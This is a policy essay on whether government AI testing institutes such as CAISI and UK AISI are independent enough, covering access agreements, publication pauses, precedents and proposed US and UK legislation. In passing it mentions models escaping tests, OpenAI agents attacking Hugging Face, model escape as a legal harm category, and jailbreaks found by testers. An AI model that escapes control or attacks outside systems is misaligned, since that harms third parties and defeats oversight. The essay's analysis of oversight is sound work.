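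The public can't see whether an institute softened a report before publishing it, so a more revealing check is to compare its reports on models it needs permission to test with its reports on models it can download. CAISI has published blunt assessments of Chinese open-weight models, but NIST's list of the centre's work includes no assessment devoted to an American model since the joint tests with Britain in late 2024. Fear of losing access could explain this, but so could confidentiality terms or CAISI's instructions to study adversaries' systems. UK AISI has published unwelcome results about both models it tests by permission and models it can download, which is better evidence of independence than anything CAISI has released.

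### What confidentiality buys

The institutes reply that companies are more candid in private and fix problems sooner. In its May 2026 announcement, NIST said the testing agreements support information-sharing and "driving voluntary product improvements". There is evidence for this. Anthropic told government testers about vulnerabilities it already knew of, and OpenAI blocked the specific attacks UK AISI had found in GPT-5.6. A company that expected every admission to be published would tell testers less.

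This is a good argument for delaying publication but a weaker one for never publishing. Security researchers often give a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it. An institute could likewise keep a working jailbreak secret until the developer has blocked it, then report what it found. Developers can be candid even if the institute discloses that a test took place, how long it lasted and which risks it covered.

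Developers also need the institutes to some extent. They get skilled testing for free, and a government test helps to reassure large customers. Anthropic's omission of UK AISI made the news, so withdrawing access can bring unwelcome publicity. CAISI has less of this protection, because outsiders seldom see its results and might not notice if a company left it out.

### What happened to CAISI in 2026

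In April, Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, lost his post as CAISI's head after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had him removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. But the Commerce Department said that Burns was still completing the hiring process when it chose Chris Fall instead, and an official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

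Burns had barely started the job, so the objection was almost certainly to his background rather than his performance. A former Anthropic employee who runs the office that tests Anthropic's models has a conflict of interest, which could have justified keeping him out of those tests. But Paul Christiano stayed on as CAISI's head of AI safety despite having worked at OpenAI, though he had left the company years earlier. Transformer's explanation, that hostility to Anthropic played a part, is more convincing than a general concern about former employers.

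The web page announcing CAISI's May agreements had disappeared by the afternoon of 11 May, and its address later led to CAISI's general site, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details* adds that neither the Commerce Department nor the White House immediately answered questions about why. The removal may have been a technical mistake, but either could easily have said so. Nothing suggests that the agreements ended.

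According to Gizmodo, the Wall Street Journal reported on 9 June, the day Anthropic released Fable 5, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models. The government forced Fable off the market three days later, so the pause came when a public assessment of the model would have been most useful.

The pause was shorter than later coverage implies. CAISI finished assessing the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on 8 July and published its findings on 17 July in NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), yet in November the Associated Press report on ABC News said that CAISI "has stopped publishing its research". CAISI judged the model's hacking ability similar to that of Opus 4.6, which was about four months older. It also found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models it used for comparison.

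Six days later the two governments published NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), shortly before the Chinese company Moonshot was due to release the model's weights. Kimi K3 completed the simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the most capable American models. NIST has since listed work on GLM-5.3, guidance on AI incidents and the draft on uplift studies.

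All the model assessments NIST has listed since June are of Chinese models, with American ones included only for comparison. The pause removed the chance of an official public report on Fable or GPT-5.6 while the government was restricting them, though it did not end an existing series of reports on American models.

CAISI still had no permanent head in November, four months after Fall resigned. No comparable removal or halt has become public in Britain, but ministers there have much the same power over UK AISI.

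Some political control is legitimate. Ministers answer to voters for public money, so they can reasonably tell an institute to study cyberattacks before biased outputs, but that doesn't entitle them to decide what a test found. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration's cuts to agencies and its susceptibility to outside interests undermine trust in its oversight of AI. If outside interests can sway ministers, political control can also give companies influence over an institute, because a company that fails to persuade the testers can lobby the ministers instead.

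### The argument over secrecy

There are good security reasons to withhold some results, since a report that describes a working attack helps attackers until the flaw is fixed. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) criticises the order's secrecy but accepts that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. The Office of Senator Budd asked for CAISI's research to be published where possible, but it also supported the NSA's involvement. In its letter, the office warned that foreign states could steal American technology or disrupt it with malicious prompts and poisoned training data.

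Hickok objects that outsiders cannot tell where the threshold is, how officials set it or whether they apply it consistently. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit body. By contrast, when the government approves medicines or checks vehicle safety, it uses some mix of published criteria, public comment and reviewable records. Hickok also doubts that many foreign governments would trust the NSA to certify AI systems for their use.

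The June decisions show why consistency matters. Anthropic received a legal order and OpenAI a request, and nobody can tell from published assessments whether the two companies' models posed different dangers. Secrecy makes it hard for a company to contest a bad decision and for the public to notice one that is too lenient.

The Kimi K3 report suggests where to draw the line between publishing findings and withholding them. It stated publicly that a model anyone, including criminals, would soon be able to download could attack a small, weakly defended network. If officials considered that safe to publish about a model anyone could run without safeguards, they can hardly call a similar summary too dangerous for a closed American model already on sale. They have a stronger case for withholding the prompts, exploits and test questions. They can also justify secrecy about an unreleased model,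 because thieves could use a high score to choose which weights to steal, but that reason weakens once the developer announces what the model can do.

### The nuclear precedent

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 made the US Atomic Energy Commission responsible for both promoting civilian nuclear power and regulating its safety. Critics argued that the commission went easy on an industry it was trying to build. At public hearings in the early 1970s, some of its own experts voiced doubts about reactors' emergency cooling systems. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 split the agency, giving regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and development to a body that later became part of the Department of Energy.

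CAISI has a similar conflict because it is part of the Commerce Department, which promotes American business. So does the British minister responsible for both AI adoption and AI security. Unlike the nuclear commission, which could refuse to license a reactor, the institutes license nothing, so the conflict could distort their reports but could not make them approve a bad model. The nuclear commission also had its own laboratories and much of the country's nuclear knowledge. But most knowledge of frontier models is inside the companies, and CAISI would not gain it by leaving the Commerce Department.

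Separation did not immediately change attitudes, either. After the Three Mile Island reactor accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that the new regulator still had some of its predecessor's promotional outlook. Others have since complained that a body responsible only for safety gives too little weight to the benefits of nuclear power. In 2024 Congress told the regulator to revise its mission so that it would not unnecessarily limit those benefits. Separate AI testers would pose less of that risk, as long as they only report what they find.

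### The transport precedent

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes and other transport accidents, is a closer match. When it began work in 1967, it made its own decisions but depended on the Department of Transportation for money and administration. The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 ended that dependence because the board's work included judging whether the department's rules and inspectors had contributed to an accident.

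Like the institutes, the board cannot make rules or punish anyone, but it publishes its conclusions and recommends changes. The transportation secretary must answer each recommendation within 90 days and give reasons for rejecting it, and these answers are public. The board must send its budget requests to Congress and the White House at the same time, which makes it harder for officials to hide a shortage of money.

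The board also uses companies' expertise but keeps control of its reports. Boeing's engineers help investigate Boeing crashes because they know the aircraft, but they take no part in the board's final analysis. In 2024, after Boeing gave reporters unpublished details of an investigation, the board cut off the company's access to information gathered in that investigation. An AI institute could similarly let a developer correct technical errors in a draft report without giving it a say in the conclusions.

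The comparison is weaker on access and secrecy. The board usually starts work after an accident and can subpoena evidence, whereas an institute needs a developer's permission to test a closed model before release. Publishing a detailed account of a jailbreak can immediately help a criminal, a risk that rarely arises when the board explains why an aircraft door broke. Accidents also leave physical evidence that several parties can examine, while a developer can change or withdraw a model after the test.

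### Which safeguards would help?

A fixed term for the director, with a short list of grounds for dismissal, would make a removal like Burns's harder. It would not have helped him if, as the Commerce Department says, he had not finished joining. It also gives less security in the United States than it appears to. In 2025 President Trump dismissed a member of the nuclear commission and a member of the transport board, although the laws for both bodies name only inefficiency, neglect of duty and malfeasance as grounds for removal. A term should come with a deadline for filling vacancies, because a government can weaken an institute just by leaving its top job empty.

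A duty to publish or explain would have done more about the June pause. Within, say, 30 days of a model's release, the institute would have to publish either its findings or a notice stating that it had tested the model, for how long and for which risks. The notice would also explain why the institute was withholding its findings, for example because a flaw had not yet been fixed, and give a date for reconsidering that decision.

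If the institute withheld biology results only when they were alarming, attackers could work out which model to try from the notice that its results had been withheld. The institute should therefore withhold the same kinds of detail for every model. Officials could still write "national security" on every notice, so someone with security clearance has to check the reasons.

Legislators can do part of that checking through closed reports. The intelligence committees in Congress and Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee can see secret material. They would need technical staff to understand the results, and they may be unable to tell voters what they learned. A prime minister can also delay a report. Boris Johnson received the British committee's report on Russian interference in October 2019 but did not clear it until after the December election, and it was published in July 2020. Closed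 reporting therefore needs a deadline, and the institute should send its report to the committee and the minister on the same day.

An outside audit is the best way to detect whether companies or ministers have softened an institute's reports. The Government Accountability Office, or the National Audit Office in Britain, could assign staff with security clearance to compare the institute's first drafts with its final reports. The institute would have to keep every draft and record who asked for each change. If a quarter of its reports had become materially weaker, a random sample of ten would include at least one of them about 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰). Comparing drafts would miss pressure that influenced testers before they wrote anything, so the auditors should also ask which tests the institute had considered and dropped.

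Conflict-of-interest rules for staff are cheaper but can leave a small team short of people. US law already bars federal employees from working on matters that affect their own finances unless they have a waiver. An institute could also ban staff from owning shares in any AI developer, keep them from testing a former employer's models for a year after leaving it, and require a waiting period before they join a company they have tested. If an institute had seven cyber specialists and three had left Anthropic within the past year, only four could test Anthropic's next model. Long waiting periods would also discourage people who already accept lower pay to work there.

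Recusal is harder for senior people. In a September 2026 letter, the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee questioned how Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, could take a global lobbying role at Anthropic and still chair ARIA, a British public agency that funds research, much of it related to AI. The chair called this "a clear conflict of interest" and asked whether any conflict is too serious for recusal to solve. ARIA does not test models, but the question applies to the institutes too. A tester can avoid one company's models for a year, but a director who did so would miss some of the institute's most important decisions. Governments should therefore set the rules for directors before choosing one, and apply them equally to candidates from every developer.

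## Should an institute have legal power to demand access or block a release?

Legislators could end an institute's dependence on developers' consent. They have four separate things to decide on:

- statutory footing, meaning an act of the legislature that sets out the institute's existence and duties
- a right to demand access to models and information about them
- a duty on developers to respond to what the institute finds
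- a power to stop a release

A legislature can adopt any of these without the others. An institute established in law may still have no right to see a model. A government may be able to stop a release without using its own testers' findings, as the United States apparently did in June 2026.

### Statutory footing

A minister can rename, move or close an institute that exists only by ministerial decision. A statute makes that harder, and it can also guarantee that senior officials hear from the institute. The AI Security and Innovation Act, the bill that would establish CAISI in law, would include the centre's director in any interagency process on AI policy that the White House convenes. According to the US House of Representatives text, the director could also send assessments straight to the National Security Council and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A warning could then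 reach the White House without first going through NIST and the commerce secretary.

A statute can also restrict an institute. This bill denies the director any regulatory or enforcement authority and bars every level of government from using information that a developer shares with CAISI to regulate the developer's related activities. That should make companies more willing to talk, but it could stop officials from acting on even the most alarming disclosures. The director may publish evaluations but does not have to, so the bill would not prevent another pause like the one in June.

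Transformer reported that the bill calls for a study of moving CAISI out of NIST. The June text says the secretary "may" conduct one, so the study is optional, and it would consider only other places within the Commerce Department.

The bill would still be an improvement, mainly because of the direct route to the White House. Lawmakers could limit the damage from the ban on regulatory use by adding an exception for evidence of severe danger.

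### A right to demand access

Careful developers are probably the most willing to let outsiders test their models, so a voluntary system may give an institute the least access to the companies it has most reason to worry about. A legal right of access would apply to every developer. The institute would also no longer be tempted to soften a harsh report for fear of losing access to the next model. The law could also specify how long a test lasts and which version of the model the institute receives.

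The main drawback of compulsion is that a company may supply only what the law lists. Anthropic voluntarily told government testers about weaknesses it already knew of, and OpenAI voluntarily switched off its account bans for the testers. Although a law can require documents, it can hardly make an engineer mention a suspicion that nobody has written down.

A right to test is also of little use to an institute that lacks testers. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, said a blueprint for compulsory testing would bind "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". Suppose five developers each release six models a year and a full evaluation occupies one team for three weeks. An institute with one team could test about 17 of the 30 models, and would have to delay the other 13 or let them through untested.

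Britain has a further problem, because the models UK AISI most wants to see are on American computers. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, but a developer could respond by launching there late. Washington could also tell the company to wait, as it did in September. A British legal power would therefore help most with products that companies are keen to sell to British customers, and very little with models they use only internally.

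### A duty to respond

Under this approach, a developer that received a finding would have to reply in writing before releasing the model. The reply, signed by a named executive, would say whether the developer intended to fix the problem, disputed the finding or accepted the risk. The US transportation secretary already has to answer accident investigators' recommendations in a similar way.

The developer would still control the release but could no longer ignore a finding without explanation. If such a duty had applied in June, British ministers would have known before the launch why Anthropic was releasing Fable 5 despite the jailbreaks UK AISI had reportedly found. The company might have had good reasons, for instance that the remaining jailbreaks were slow and needed rare skill.

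Companies could comply with a carefully worded letter that commits them to nothing, so someone has to judge whether a reply is adequate, and the penalty for an inadequate one has to be large enough to matter. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the draft Great American AI Act would fine developers $1 million per violation, including for failing to report a hazard found by their auditors. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much every 26 minutes.

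Even so, a duty to respond is the easiest of the four to justify, because the institute only has to describe what it found, which is what testers do best. It doesn't have to predict how many people a model will harm.

### A power to stop a release

One argument for a legal power to block releases is that once a developer publishes a model's weights, no later order can recall the copies. Another is that the US government already stops releases when it wants to. In June it used export law to do so, gave several different reasons and published no assessment. A law written for the purpose could require evidence, set a time limit and allow an appeal.

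The first argument against letting an institute block releases is that its tests would sometimes flag safe models. Suppose 2 in every 100 new models are too dangerous to release, and a test catches 90% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. Of 100 models, the test would flag about 1.8 dangerous ones and 9.8 safe ones, so fewer than one flag in six would be correct. If officials stopped only models that also failed a second, independent test with the same accuracy, about 62% of those decisions would be correct, but they would miss 19% of the dangerous models instead of 10%. A single bad result is therefore a good reason to pause a release briefly, but not to ban it.

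If an institute wrongly blocks a model, the developer loses sales, and hospitals and banks lose a tool for finding their own weaknesses. Blocking a release also can't prevent harm that happens during development, such as the escapes from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic. And American officials cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing weights.

The legal threshold is hard to set. Anthropic's draft of a federal AI bill, which leaked in October 2026, would let the Commerce Department ask a judge to block a model that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*,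 credits the company with proposing a test that courts could enforce, but expects the outcome to depend on the burden of proof and the meaning of "imminent".

A judge would want to know how likely the model was to cause harm on that scale, but nobody can convert a test score into an expected number of casualties. It would be easier to prove that a model had crossed a threshold defined by what it can do with specified resources.

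Hashim argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now (*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, 2026). That would be true if the court procedure replaced the export powers that took Fable 5 offline in an evening. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

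### Five bills in Congress

The five main American proposals range from writing CAISI's current work into law to licensing every advanced model. In the table, "verification organisations" are private bodies that audit developers.

| Bill | Status in early December 2026 | Who tests | Who decides | What officials could stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Passed a House committee in June | CAISI, if the developer agrees | The developer | Nothing |
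| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Verification organisations licensed by CAISI | The developer | No release on an audit's recommendation alone |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Revision of a bill introduced in July | Verification organisations | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Dangerous models, but without binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Announced for introduction in the Senate on 3 December | Verification organisations | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The release of any covered model it has not approved |
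| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | The commerce secretary | Models that fall short of federal standards or seem unacceptably dangerous |

The Great American AI Act would take CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department, according to Transformer. CAISI would license and oversee auditors, and developers would have to hire an auditor but could ignore its recommendations. CAISI would therefore regulate auditors more than AI companies. The trade group NetChoice still objected, telling the Washington Examiner that the audits and data-sharing could put trade secrets at risk.

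Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but judged that as written it would do more harm than good because it would override state AI laws.

On 23 July 2026 Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the draft's oversight provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements that increase with the size of the developer, including independent audits and incident reports. The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the same threshold as California's law, according to the Office of Congresswoman Trahan (2026). The original bill set national standards to avoid differing state rules. Trahan's later revision leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte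 has not formally joined it.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares this revision with the two newest proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act, by Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, would require approval before each release. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. But the administration denies that companies need its permission, so the bill would turn informal pressure into a legal requirement.

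Licensing is an old proposal. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says OpenAI openly advocated it around the time of the Bletchley summit. In September 2026, Schiff praised the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* and said a law should require them everywhere.

The SAFE AI Act goes further. It is the only bipartisan bill of the three, sponsored by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before internal use as well as before release. This would cover the months of internal use that most testing now misses. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against outsiders, such as the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face.

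CAISI could also require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and maintain a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without people. No American institute has had a comparable power. Exercising it would require a reliable measure of capability growth, and evaluators still disagree about how far apart today's models are.

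Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, but the commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) says this power is for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The regulator needs some of the 18 months to hire staff and write standards. But if the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every three to six months, it would grow between eightfold and 64-fold over those 18 months. Congress could shorten the risky period by giving evaluators their right of access early and leaving the detailed standards until later.

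None of these bills was close to becoming law in early December. Eleven AI bills had cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Democrats will control the next Congress, which should help the stronger bills, but those bills would still need either the signature of a president who calls his own testing system voluntary or enough votes to override his veto.

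### Britain's promised bill

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. That November Peter Kyle, then science secretary, said legislation would make the companies' voluntary testing commitments binding and turn the institute into a body at arm's length from ministers. Such legislation would have given the institute a statutory footing and some right of access.

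By mid-2026 members of both Houses were still asking where the bill was. In Commons questions on 20 May, reproduced by Westminster Brief, the Liberal Democrat spokesperson asked, "Where is the Government's AI Bill?" Kanishka Narayan, the minister, described the government's plan for AI growth but gave no date. When another MP asked whether voluntary commitments were enough, Narayan pointed to existing rules on how people use AI and to new powers over illegal content from chatbots.

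The Labour MP Anneliese Dodds argued that UK AISI's testing had not stopped xAI's Grok from producing more than three million sexualised images. Narayan answered that many of the images were already illegal. The case is a good reason to enforce existing laws but a weak argument for giving UK AISI the power to block models, because a test for cyberattacks or biological weapons would not have looked for such images.

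In the Lords on 16 June, a peer asked for UK AISI to draw up red lines for the promised bill. The minister preferred to rely on sector regulators and said that developers respect the institute and "that is why it has early access", according to UK Parliament's record.

Sector regulators can deal with many uses of AI. A health regulator, for example, can act against an unsafe diagnostic tool in a hospital. But no sector regulator is clearly responsible for a general-purpose model that helps criminals attack hospitals, banks and power stations, especially before its release. The minister's second argument is stronger, because UK AISI depends on goodwill for access to American models.

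In early December 2026 UK AISI still had no statutory footing and no power to demand a model or delay one.

### Would companies still be candid?

The British minister argues that companies cooperate because the institute cannot punish them. The opposing argument is that companies and officials can ignore a body without powers. There is some evidence for both.

Developers have repaired flaws that the testers reported privately, but in those cases the company and the institute wanted the same thing. OpenAI, for example, did not want to launch GPT-5.6 with a jailbreak that UK AISI could describe to it. Such repairs also burden a developer less than a three-month delay would. The public record contains no clear case in which an institute, acting alone, persuaded a developer to postpone a major launch for that long, so voluntary cooperation has not yet been shown to work in the hardest cases.

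CAISI's small part in the June decisions does not show that it needs power over developers, because if anyone ignored CAISI, its superiors in government did.

Aviation has dealt with a similar conflict. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend pilots' licences, invited pilots to report safety problems in confidence. Many did not trust the agency, so NASA took over collecting the reports the next year. NASA removes the names, and the FAA agrees not to use the reports to punish people, except in cases of accidents or crimes. The FAA keeps its full powers to inspect aircraft and investigate by other means.

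The comparison with aviation suggests that officials can punish companies without discouraging candour if they treat problems a company reports more leniently than problems they discover themselves. An AI law could promise no fine for a flaw that a developer promptly reports and repairs, while penalising one that it hides. Anonymity would work less well for AI than for aviation, because a report about "a leading developer" could refer to only a few companies.

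Bank examiners can see a bank's records whether or not its managers are friendly, so they depend less on their candour. Embedded evaluators with a legal right to read logs would be in a similar position. If engineers became guarded, the evaluators would lose some informal help but could still find many of the same facts themselves.

A right of access is less likely to damage cooperation than a power to punish, because a company that knows testers will get access anyway has a reason to help them finish quickly.

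### Separating the tester from the decision-maker

If the same body tests a model and decides whether it can be released, every conversation with a tester could affect that decision. The testers may also become reluctant to admit that an earlier test was wrong, because the mistake would have cost a company millions. A separate decision-maker would let the institute say plainly what it found and how uncertain it is.

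The separation can go too far. The AI Security and Innovation Act's ban on regulatory use might prevent a regulator from using the information it most needed. The opposite mistake is to let the decision-maker act without looking at the tests, as Lutnick may have done in June. A good law would require the institute to issue a written finding before any order lasting more than a few days, and an official who rejected the finding to give written reasons. The developer could then appeal to a court, which would check whether the official had followed the evidence and the law.

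Four of the proposals separate the roles in some way. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts use private testers and a public decision-maker. Anthropic's draft would leave the decision to a judge. Under the SAFE AI Act, the commerce secretary could block a release, but CAISI would set some of the binding rules for companies, so developers would probably still treat its evaluators as part of the regulator. A 2025 Senate bill would have put the testing programme in the Energy Department and kept models off the market until they met its safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025).

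Using private testers would reduce the number of people the government needs to hire, but there aren't yet enough of them. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. That is a good argument for having government testers assess national-security risks, though private firms could still check whether developers follow their own procedures.

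Separation also causes delay, because a test, a decision and an appeal take longer than an order from a single official. The decision-maker therefore needs the power to order a short emergency pause, perhaps ten days, that lapses unless the institute's findings support it.

### A refusal two weeks before release

Suppose an American developer plans to release a closed model in two weeks. It tells CAISI that it will not supply a version without safeguards, because the launch is already late and its own tests found nothing alarming.

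Under the current voluntary system, CAISI can offer a shorter test or more secure arrangements. If the company still refuses, CAISI can only tell the commerce secretary and the White House. The White House may press the company to wait, or the Commerce Department may try another export-control order of doubtful legality. If officials do nothing, the model comes out on the 15th and CAISI tests it as an ordinary customer, with the safeguards on. UK AISI would be in the same position, with less chance of help from the company's own government.

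Under the revised FRONTIER Act, the company would deal with a private verification organisation instead of CAISI. Refusing evaluation would presumably break the bill's rules, and the new regulator could block a model it judged dangerous. But the bill has no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator could not block the model for failing one. It would have to argue that the model was dangerous without the test that might have shown it. It might be able to do this if an earlier version had worrying results, but it would have little evidence if the developer was new.

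Under the MONITOR Act, the company could not release the model without approval. It would lose sales each day it refused the test, so it would probably agree by the 2nd or 3rd. The danger is that a company could cooperate fully and still miss its launch because the testers have a two-month queue. The regulator would then be under pressure to approve models after a superficial check.

Once the SAFE AI Act was fully in force, government evaluators would have been inside the company for months and would have tested the model before the company's staff began using it. If the company refused access on the 1st, it would be shutting out people who already knew a good deal about the model. The commerce secretary could block the release based on their earlier results, and the company could face civil penalties.

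For the first 18 months after the bill became law, the secretary would have only the emergency power. To use it on the 14th, officials would need evidence of serious and immediate danger, and the most likely source of that evidence would have been the test the company had refused.
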